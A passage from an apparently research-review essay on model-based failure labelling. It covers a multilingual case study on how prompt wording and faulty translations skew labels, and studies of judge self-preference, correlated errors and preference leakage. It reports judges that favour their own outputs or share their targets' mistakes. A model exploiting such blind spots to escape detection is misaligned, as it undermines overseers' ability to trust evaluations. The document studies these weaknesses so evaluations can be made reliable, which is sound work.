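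The order effect in Beesetty's study comes from a rule that runs after the labeller finishes. Models can also favour options because of their position in a list. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) varied the order in which a prompt listed five possible scores for a text. A model with no positional preference would choose each position 20% of the time. When scoring summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, whereas GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time. The options were scores, so the result may not apply to failure categories. If it does, two labellers could disagree partly because one favours the top of the list and the other the bottom.

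### People agree with each other but not with the labeller

Beesetty next had native speakers of all 11 languages review 179 of the transcripts, with one reviewer per language. They decided whether the final answer was right and, if not, whether the target had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. They saw neither the name of the category nor Claude's verdict.

The reviewers and Claude agreed in 97.8% of cases on whether the answer was right (kappa = 0.932). All four disagreements involved transcripts with missing text. The table compares the reviewers' labels with Claude's for the 142 answers the reviewers judged wrong.

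| | Reviewer: Collapse | Reviewer: not Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Claude: Collapse | 38 | 56 |
| Claude: not Collapse | 14 | 34 |

They agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 failures, so Pr(a) is 72/142, or 0.507. Claude labelled 94 of the failures as Collapse (66.2%) and the reviewers labelled 52 (36.6%). The agreement expected by chance is therefore

Pr(e) = 0.662 × 0.366 + 0.338 × 0.634 ≈ 0.457

and kappa is (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457), or about 0.09. With less rounding it is 0.093. Neither label is rare enough to distort kappa, and the raw agreement is close to what coin tosses would produce.

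The low figure may mean that the category is too vague for anyone to apply consistently, or that Claude applied it differently from everyone else. To find out, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 failures without seeing the first reviewer's labels. The second group marked 21 failures as unclear. On the remaining 121, the two groups agreed 83.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.659. Claude's kappa was 0.074 with the first group and 0.094 with the second.

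So people can apply the category fairly consistently. Leaving out the 21 unclear cases raises agreement somewhat. Kappa falls to 0.467 if they all count as Collapse, but hardly changes if they all count as not Collapse. Both groups read the same worked example, in which a model calculates a quantity and then omits it from the last step. Some of their agreement may come from following that example closely, and reviewers with a different example might have classified some cases differently.

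Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu (2026), in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, found a similar difference between people and models. Two people sorted 300 outputs into six categories and agreed on 93.0% of them. Two labelling passes by models matched on 71.3% of another 600 outputs. One category, Confidence Snowballing, is close to Drift because it covers a single early error that spreads through otherwise correct reasoning. The two people agreed on it in every case, while the model passes had 0% agreement. Oladri and colleagues treat their results for this category with caution but didn't test whether clearer instructions would help.

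Models do agree with people on some sets of categories. *EVIDENT* (2026) studies agents that operate software through its screen, and sorts their runs into four outcomes, including task failure and "hallucinated success". Three model judges each labeled 126 runs, and their agreement with the human labels ranged from a kappa of 0.817 to 0.871. The outcomes are mutually exclusive by definition and mostly concern what happened in a run. Collapse is harder to judge because it concerns how the target arrived at its mistake.

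### The same model with different instructions

Beesetty identified four differences between the instructions given to Claude and those given to the reviewers. Claude's definition of Collapse covered anything the target had "noticed or invented", while the reviewers' covered only what it had noticed. Claude searched every transcript for evidence of each failure mode, which may encourage a model to find some. The reviewers instead answered one yes-or-no question about answers they had judged wrong. Only the reviewers had an example. Finally, Claude's prompt included an instruction to judge against the reference answer.

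Beesetty then gave Claude the reviewers' instructions word for word and had it relabel the 142 failures. Claude now marked some failures as unclear, leaving 106 on which it and both groups of reviewers gave a definite label. On these, its kappa with the second group was 0.636, compared with 0.147 for its original labels, and its kappa with the first group was 0.537. Skipping hard cases explains little of the improvement, because removing those cases raised the kappa of the original labels only from 0.094 to 0.147.

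Claude's labels under the two prompts agreed with a kappa of only 0.197. Claude and DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed more closely when both used the original prompt, with a kappa of 0.333.

Rewording the prompt in ErrorMap also changed many diagnoses, but there were no human labels to show which version was better. Here, the new prompt clearly brought Claude closer to the reviewers. The reviewers worked from a narrower definition, though, so their reading isn't necessarily the correct one. A developer who wants to count details that a target invents and then drops might prefer the original prompt. The new prompt also made all four changes at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

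### What the experiment leaves open about the model

Beesetty concludes that the instructions, not the judge model, caused most of the gap. The evidence for this is strong for Claude, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen2.5-32b labelled the failures only under the original prompt, where the choice of model also made a large difference. The table shows how often each labeller chose Collapse for the 121 failures that both groups of reviewers labelled clearly. The figures for Claude and DeepSeek under the original prompt follow from the published agreement figures, and Claude's figure under the reviewers' instructions covers only 106 failures.

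| Labeller | Instructions | Failures labelled Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Original | about 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Original | about 61% |
| Qwen2.5-32b | Original | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reviewers' | 44.3% |
| First group of reviewers | Reviewers' | 40.5% |
| Second group of reviewers | Reviewers' | 42.1% |

Replacing Claude with Qwen lowered the share by about 55 points, while changing Claude's instructions lowered it by about 25, so the model had the larger effect on the share. The prompt had the larger effect on agreement with people, because none of the three models had a kappa above 0.1 with either group under the original instructions. Qwen's kappa was below zero, slightly worse than chance.

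The study shows a large prompt effect for one model, but it did not test Qwen or DeepSeek with the reviewers' instructions. If Qwen had also labelled about 42% of the failures as Collapse and largely agreed with the reviewers on which ones, the choice of model would hardly matter once the instructions were clear. If it had stayed near 13%, a developer would need both a good prompt and a suitable model.

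Two larger experiments varied both the model and the prompt, though on simpler tasks. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models, including Claude Sonnet 5, decide whether 600 answers to very hard questions matched the reference answers, using prompts with three levels of detail. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, so most cases were easy to judge. On the 47 answers that divided them, changing only the model changed the verdict 36.5% of the time, and changing only the prompt changed it 17.5% of the time.

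The prompt still affected the kind of mistake the judges made. Accepting wrong answers accounted for 81.3% of their errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. This matters when collecting failures because a wrong answer that a judge accepts never reaches the categoriser.

The second experiment, *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026), tested each of four open models with nine prompting strategies in 27 languages and collected over a million quality scores. The judge model accounted for 8.7% of the variation in scores and the prompting strategy for 1.2%. The interaction between them accounted for a further 5.6%, meaning the same prompt change affected models differently. Writing the instructions in the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points on a five-point scale but lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32.

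The prompts varied in different ways, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with Beesetty's. Mehrabi and colleagues gave every judge the same scoring criteria and changed how it applied them. Vaugrante and Hagendorff mostly changed the amount of guidance. Both studies kept the question the same, whereas Beesetty's two prompts differed in both the definition of the category and the question about it, so a larger effect is unsurprising. The interaction that Mehrabi and colleagues found is a reason not to assume that Qwen would have improved as much as Claude did.

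The closest evidence on that point comes from political science. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three people classify texts from 14 published studies using the same written rules. The rules for one task were vague, and clarifying them increased agreement among the people and among the more capable models. The paper limits this conclusion to "sufficiently capable" models. Clear rules may therefore make strong labellers nearly interchangeable without doing the same for weak ones, though the study didn't test this on texts describing model failures.

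### Faults in the test that look like faults in the target

Under the original prompt, Claude gave the Collapse label to 1.81 times as many failures as the first group of reviewers did. Beesetty split the results by language and found that almost all of the excess came from Telugu, Swahili and Bengali. Beesetty then read the individual problems and found a cause other than Claude being too harsh on reasoning in less widely used languages, which the split could have suggested.

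One round of the test used two versions of a problem about dogs and puppies with spots. In English, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots". The Bengali and Chinese translations say only that each has 13 puppies. Ibrahim has 702 puppies, so the missing words make a large difference:

- With the spots, 801 of the 900 animals count as spotted, which gives the reference answer of 89%.
- Without them, only 99 of the 900 count, which gives 11%.

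All 12 targets scored zero on this round in both languages. Many had correctly solved the problem as written and answered 11%. But Claude was judging against a reference answer of 89%, so a target that mentioned 702 puppies and left them out of the spotted total appeared to have identified relevant information and then failed to use it. Claude labelled 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese failures as Collapse, while the first group of reviewers labelled four and the second labelled eight. One reviewer in the second group noted, without being asked, that the problem never mentioned spots on Ibrahim's puppies.

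When Beesetty removed the whole round, Claude labelled 56.5% of the remaining 85 failures as Collapse, and the reviewers labelled 48.2%. The ratio of Claude's rate to the reviewers' fell from 1.81 to 1.17. Within the round, it was 4.18. The two bad translations don't fully explain the gap, because Claude also labelled far more failures as Collapse than the reviewers did in the round's intact languages, at 76.0% against 28.0%. But 21 of the 25 failures in those languages were in Telugu, and Beesetty was the Telugu reviewer in the first group.

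Removing the round brought the overall shares close together but improved agreement on individual failures much less, with kappa rising only from 0.093 to 0.180. Claude and the reviewers found roughly the same amount of Collapse, but often in different transcripts.

Beesetty found other faulty translations by checking whether each problem contained the same numbers in every language. One Chinese problem should have said that eight apartments were vacant in each of five complexes, but it said that every apartment was vacant, which changes the number of vacancies from 40 to 500. This check is quick, but it can't find the missing spots, because the Bengali and Chinese versions contain all the right numbers.

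Another method is to look for questions that most strong models get wrong. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, used it to find errors in MGSM, an earlier multilingual mathematics test, and then had a model retranslate the suspect questions. This method would have flagged the puppies at once, but it can miss errors that don't stop models from answering correctly. For example, most models still answered correctly when a translation said Thursday instead of Tuesday.

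In that test, GPT-5 scored 17.6 points lower in French than in English. After Peter and colleagues corrected the questions and the program that reads the final answers, the gap fell to 1.2 points. The program had been misreading French numbers such as 2.000, which means two thousand. A categoriser given the original failures might have reported a weakness in French-language mathematics that hardly existed.

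Prejzner found that scoring rules can create failures too. One set of tasks counted any tool use as a failure, but the prompt didn't forbid tools. Other answers failed because the model rounded a number correctly partway through or returned the right number in the wrong data format. In the first full run, rounding affected 14 of 96 arithmetic failures, enough to make performance seem to collapse at a milder level of compression than it did. A labeller that reads only the transcript and the verdict will probably blame the target for such failures, because it isn't given the scoring rule that caused them.

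### One category, few raters

The study covers one failure mode, which Beesetty defined, on eight kinds of school mathematics problem. A category with clearer boundaries, such as a wrong unit, might depend much less on the prompt, and a vaguer one even more. Each group of reviewers had only one person per language, so a strict reviewer would look the same in the results as a language with unusual failures. Claude labelled 81.8% of the Swahili failures as Collapse and the Swahili reviewer labelled 18.2%, but with one reviewer there is no way to tell why they differed.

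The sample also doesn't represent all the failures. Beesetty chose transcripts partly by Claude's labels, to include enough of each kind, and Bengali alone supplied 31 of the 142 failures. If every language counts equally, Claude's excess over the reviewers is 1.38 instead of 1.81. The sample is too small to show whether better labels would change the ranking of the 12 targets, which is often what developers want to know.

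Claude Sonnet 5 was also one of the 12 targets, so it labelled 195 of its own transcripts. It was the only target whose leading category stayed the same when the tests changed places, and it had by far the fewest failures that fitted several categories. Its mistakes may simply be easier to classify. It may also have labelled its own transcripts more favourably, but this study can't test that because no other model labelled all the transcripts.

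### Four checks before comparing failure rates

Beesetty proposes four checks for anyone who plans to compare how often different models show a failure mode.

| Check | Extra work | Result in this study |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order in which the program tests the categories | One more pass over the saved labels | The leading category changed in 11 of 12 targets |
| Report how many failures fit several categories | None | 50.1% did |
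| Have people label a sample that includes the hard cases | 179 transcripts, then 142 again | Kappa was 0.093 with the labeller and 0.659 between people |
| Trace any one-sided gap between people and the labeller to individual problems | One further breakdown of the results | A faulty problem explained much of the excess |

The third check depends on which cases people see. When reviewers for only six languages had replied, Claude had labelled 62.1% of the failures as Collapse and the reviewers 58.6%, with a kappa of 0.280. Claude seemed not to overuse the label, because the first reviews covered the languages in which the targets did best. A second reviewer also matters, because with only one, Beesetty would have concluded that the category itself was unusable.

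People rarely do this checking. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of language-technology papers, which found that fewer than 8% of the studies that used a model as a judge compared its judgments with human ones.

The first two checks require a labeller that records every category for which it finds evidence. ErrorMap's labeller assigns only the best category to each error, so its saved labels can't be reordered. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues would have to run it again and let it choose several categories per error. None of the four checks changes the labelling model. Running DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen2.5-32b on the 142 failures with the reviewers' instructions would take 284 more labels and would show how much the choice of labeller still matters when the instructions are clear.

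## Self-preference and shared errors: when the categoriser resembles its target

In Automated Capability Discovery, GPT-4o wrote, answered and graded its own tests, and in Beesetty's study Claude Sonnet 5 labelled some of its own transcripts. Such set-ups are circular. If the model that describes the failures resembles the model that produced them, the list may leave out or play down the faults they share. Three mechanisms could cause this, and the table applies each to the school target, which answered that 5 miles are 3.1 kilometres.

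| Mechanism | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | The categoriser also believes that 5 miles are 3.1 kilometres, so it sees no failure | It misses failures mainly on questions that it gets wrong itself, whoever wrote the answer |
| Self-preference | The categoriser knows the answer is 8.0 but calls the error a minor slip, because the working reads like its own | It describes the same error more harshly in another model's answer, or after someone rewords the answer |
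| Weaknesses remembered from training | The categoriser lists negative numbers, although none of the six questions involves them | The same entry appears when the prompt contains no failures |

Tong and colleagues tested for remembered weaknesses by having GPT-4 name CLIP's failures without any data. Most other research concerns shared errors and self-preference.

### Shared errors

Suppose a target and a categoriser each get 20% of 1,000 four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 40 questions, and they choose the same wrong option on about a third of those. A categoriser without an answer key would then overlook about 13 of the target's 200 failures. If instead both are wrong on 120 questions and choose the same wrong option 60% of the time, the categoriser would overlook 72 of the 200 failures.

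Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

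Choosing a model from another developer reduces shared errors less than one might expect. On Helm, two models from the same developer agreed on their errors only about two percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy mattered much more. According to the regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13 points more often than two average ones. On the second leaderboard, a shared developer added nearly seven points, a shared architecture nearly eight, and higher accuracy five. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public statement linking the two models.

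Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Many models pick the same tempting wrong option, and a mistake in the answer key makes two correct models look as if they share an error. Answer-key mistakes would affect the figures for strong models most.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity with a relative of Cohen's kappa that they call CAPA:

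CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed chance that two models give the same answer, and c_exp is the chance that independent models with the same accuracies would do so. In the example with overlapping errors, the models agree on 720 right answers and 72 wrong ones, so c_obs is 0.792. Independent models would agree on about 653 answers, so c_exp is 0.653 and CAPA is 0.40. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its top choice.

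Nine judge models then decided whether free-text answers from other models were right, without seeing the answer key. They gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. The higher scores are partly deserved, because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Because the judges had no answer key, this design can't distinguish a judge that makes the same mistake as the other model from one that scores a familiar style more highly.

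Reading a wrong answer can also lead a judge to make an error it would not have made alone. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that judges often repeated the mistake in the answer they were grading, even on basic mathematics problems they could solve. The estimate of 13 overlooked failures may therefore be too low even for models with independent errors.

However, a model doesn't always miss its own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) shows that models often correct an error in text from outside but leave the identical error alone in their own output. This "blind spot" was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. According to the summary in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), it averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, and adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. A categoriser normally receives the target's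 answer as outside text, where models are more likely to correct errors.

### Self-preference

Researchers had already noticed that models tend to favour their own outputs. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether this happens because the models recognise those outputs. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 2,000 news articles, and each compared its own summaries with summaries by the other models and by people. If two models judged the same pairs identically, their preferences for their own summaries would add up to 1, but the actual sums were higher.

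Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time, and the better a model recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them. The researchers also labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary falsely labelled as their own, which is a good reason to leave the target's name out of a categoriser's prompt.

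But a judge may also choose its own inferior answer because it can't tell which answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this when they reran four earlier studies, including this one. They replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and kept the competing answer the same. They then counted self-preference as how much more often the judge chose its own answer than the replacement. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the originally measured bias remained.

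The effect changed direction for GPT-4's news summaries. On one dataset, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries an average probability of 49.2%, 17.8 points less than it gave other models' inferior summaries. That comparison covers only 59 articles, and GPT-5, another OpenAI model, decided which summaries were inferior. On MMLU, however, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers over other models' by 23.3 points, although this figure comes from only 58 questions.

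The distinction affects which remedy to choose. If a judge cannot assess hard questions, replacing it with an equally weak model from another developer will change little.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or whether code passes a given test. Twelve models answered the questions and judged one another's answers. For each judge, the researchers looked at criteria the answers had failed and calculated

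ratio = share of its own failed criteria that the judge passes / average share for unrelated models

A judge has a ratio of 1.5 if it passes 15% of the criteria that its own outputs failed and 10% of those that other models' outputs failed. The table gives the ratios for five judges. No program could check the medical answers, so the reference was a majority vote of five models.

| Judge | Instructions | Programming tests | Medical answers |
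|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

In the instructions column, only Qwen's ratio is clearly different from 1. The programming results are more striking, especially for gpt-oss-120b, the categoriser behind ErrorAtlas. GPT-5's ratio of 20 is based on few mistakes, because the model judged 97% of the tests correctly. The ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of four groups of questions of similar difficulty, so difficulty doesn't fully explain it. GPT-5 may still have repeated, as a judge, the reasoning that led to the bug in its code, which would be a shared error rather than a preference for its own text.

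A model can also be biased against its own output. On the medical answers, Llama 4 Maverick judged its own more harshly than those of unrelated models. *Play Favorites* (2025) similarly found that Llama 3 8B was unusually harsh when judging the faithfulness of its own output.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a target trained on its answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained small student models on the answers. The three teachers judged the students against each other. The leakage score is the percentage by which a teacher's rating of its own student exceeds the average of that rating and another teacher's rating of the same student. If a student wins 60% of comparisons according to its own teacher and 40% according to the other, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

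With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, the score was 23.6% for one type of student and 27.9% for another. With GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero for both. That doesn't prove GPT-4o and Llama judged fairly, because two judges with the same bias would also produce a score near zero.

The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers.

| Relation | Leakage score |
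|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges recognised their students' answers no better than chance, so hiding the target's name would not remove this bias. Much of the bias seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest for questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and higher for writing and programming.

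Developers rarely disclose all their training data, so a categoriser from one company may have supplied training text for a target from another, making the two more closely related than their names suggest.

### Scoring failures and naming them

None of these studies required a model to name failure modes itself. Kim and colleagues counted wrong answers that models shared, while Goel and colleagues and Pombal and colleagues measured how models judged single answers. Panickssery and colleagues, Roytburg and colleagues and Li and colleagues studied models' preferences between texts. In the closest study, Beesetty's, Claude had to identify a type of failure, but from fixed categories. No published study appears to have tested directly whether a categoriser finds fewer or milder failure modes in models from its own family.

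A model that scores answers leniently doesn't necessarily produce a lenient list of failures. ErrorMap's categoriser starts with answers already scored as wrong, so it can't drop a failure by accepting the answer, although it could attribute the error to the question or use milder wording. In the open-ended tasks of Automated Capability Discovery, however, a lenient grade removes the failure before it can be described.

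A direct test would need two categorisers from different model families, a target from each family, and failures with known causes. Suppose a GPT categoriser finds six of ten known failure modes in a GPT target and eight of ten in a Claude target. The GPT target's failures may be harder to describe. But if a Claude categoriser finds eight in the GPT target and six in the Claude target, difficulty can't explain both results. Researchers could then give the categorisers the correct answers. If that closed the gap, shared errors would be the likely cause, whereas self-preference would be more likely if the gap closed only after they reworded the targets' answers.

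### What each remedy can fix

| Remedy | Shared errors | Self-preference | Weaknesses remembered from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categoriser from another developer | Reduces them if the models err differently | Reduces it, unless the target learned from the categoriser | Little effect |
| Panel of several models | Reduces them if the models err differently | Reduces it | Little effect |
| Correct answers or program checks | Expose wrong answers | Remove it only from verdicts that a program gives | No effect |
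| Testing descriptions on new data | No effect on missed failures | Little effect | Exposes entries that don't fit the target |
| Human sample | Exposes them | Exposes it | Exposes them if people check the entries against the failures |

The best evidence for using another developer's model comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025). They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, with one model solving problems and another, the verifier, accepting or rejecting the solutions. They measured the benefit of verification as the precision of the accepted answers minus the solver's accuracy. If a solver is right on 60 of 100 problems and the verifier accepts 70 answers, of which 56 are right, the precision is 56/70 = 0.80 and the benefit is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20.

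For the strongest families tested, this benefit was largest when the verifier came from another family and minimal when a model checked its own answers. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, even when the two came from different families. A developer should therefore look for a categoriser that solves problems differently from the target model, since choosing one from another family doesn't guarantee this.

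Checking helped most in mathematics and logic and least in factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing one. This limits Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' reply that checking is easier than generating. Running the same categoriser repeatedly can't replace using an outside model. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) finds that errors a model repeats in every sample don't become rarer as models get larger, but often differ between models.

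Panels also work better when their members make different errors. If three checkers are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. If they always err together, it is wrong 20% of the time. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel from other families chose better answers than the model that had written the candidates on all seven benchmarks, though some of that advantage may come from having several votes. A five-family panel reduced self-preference in Pombal and colleagues' study but did not eliminate it, and the quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families. Of the three judges in *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least stable and agreed least with people when used alone, which is a reason to choose panel members carefully.

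A majority vote works better for combining verdicts than for combining lists of failure modes. If only one categoriser lists a failure mode, a vote would remove it, even though the panel was meant to add such entries. It makes more sense to pool the lists and test every entry.

*Differences That Matter* (2025) looks for a target model's weaknesses by finding questions on which the target disagrees with a consensus of other models. This misses any error that the target shares with the consensus, and it can count a question that only the target gets right as a weakness. Using the method therefore requires assuming that questions of the second kind don't explain the disagreements it finds.

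Giving the categoriser correct answers addresses shared errors more directly, provided it follows them. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and had 13 judges grade answers against the replacements. On science questions with random replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, because it often followed its own knowledge instead of the reference. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

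The case that matters for circularity is the reverse of a wrong reference, because the reference is right and the categoriser is wrong. Lee and colleagues also have encouraging evidence on this case. They selected questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, then compared how accurately it graded with that reference and with its own answer as the reference. On one set of general-knowledge questions, the accuracy was almost the same. Judges therefore seem able to use a correct answer they would not have given, though a strong misconception might be harder to overcome.

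A correct answer shows that 3.1 kilometres is wrong but not why the target gave that figure, so the categoriser can still describe the failure too mildly. Clear criteria don't remove self-preference either, as the programming tests showed. Where a program can run a test, the verdict should come from the program rather than the model.

A categoriser can still list weaknesses it learned about in training, but new data can show whether they apply to the target. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) uses held-out data to test model-written descriptions of how two models differ, although its evaluation can't detect differences that the descriptions omit.

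Researchers can use human samples to detect all three mechanisms and to correct a bias. Li and colleagues compared five ways of reducing GPT-4's bias towards student models, which are trained on its outputs. They measured how often GPT-4 chose its student's answer when people preferred the other one, minus how often it made the opposite mistake. The difference was 17.8 points at first. Adjusting the scores with a separate sample reduced it to 7.3, while reasoning step by step reduced it only to 15.6. Prompting and paraphrasing didn't help.

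A second model can miss what people find. In Beesetty's study, switching from Claude to DeepSeek-V4-Pro under the original prompt did not bring the labels any closer to those of the native speakers.

People need to read some of the answers the judge accepted, because these include the errors it shares with the model it is judging. In the example with overlapping errors, a judge without an answer key accepts 792 answers, of which 72 are wrong. A random sample of 100 accepted answers would contain about nine failures, compared with two if the models' errors were independent. A sample drawn only from the reported failures would contain none of the wrong answers the judge accepted.
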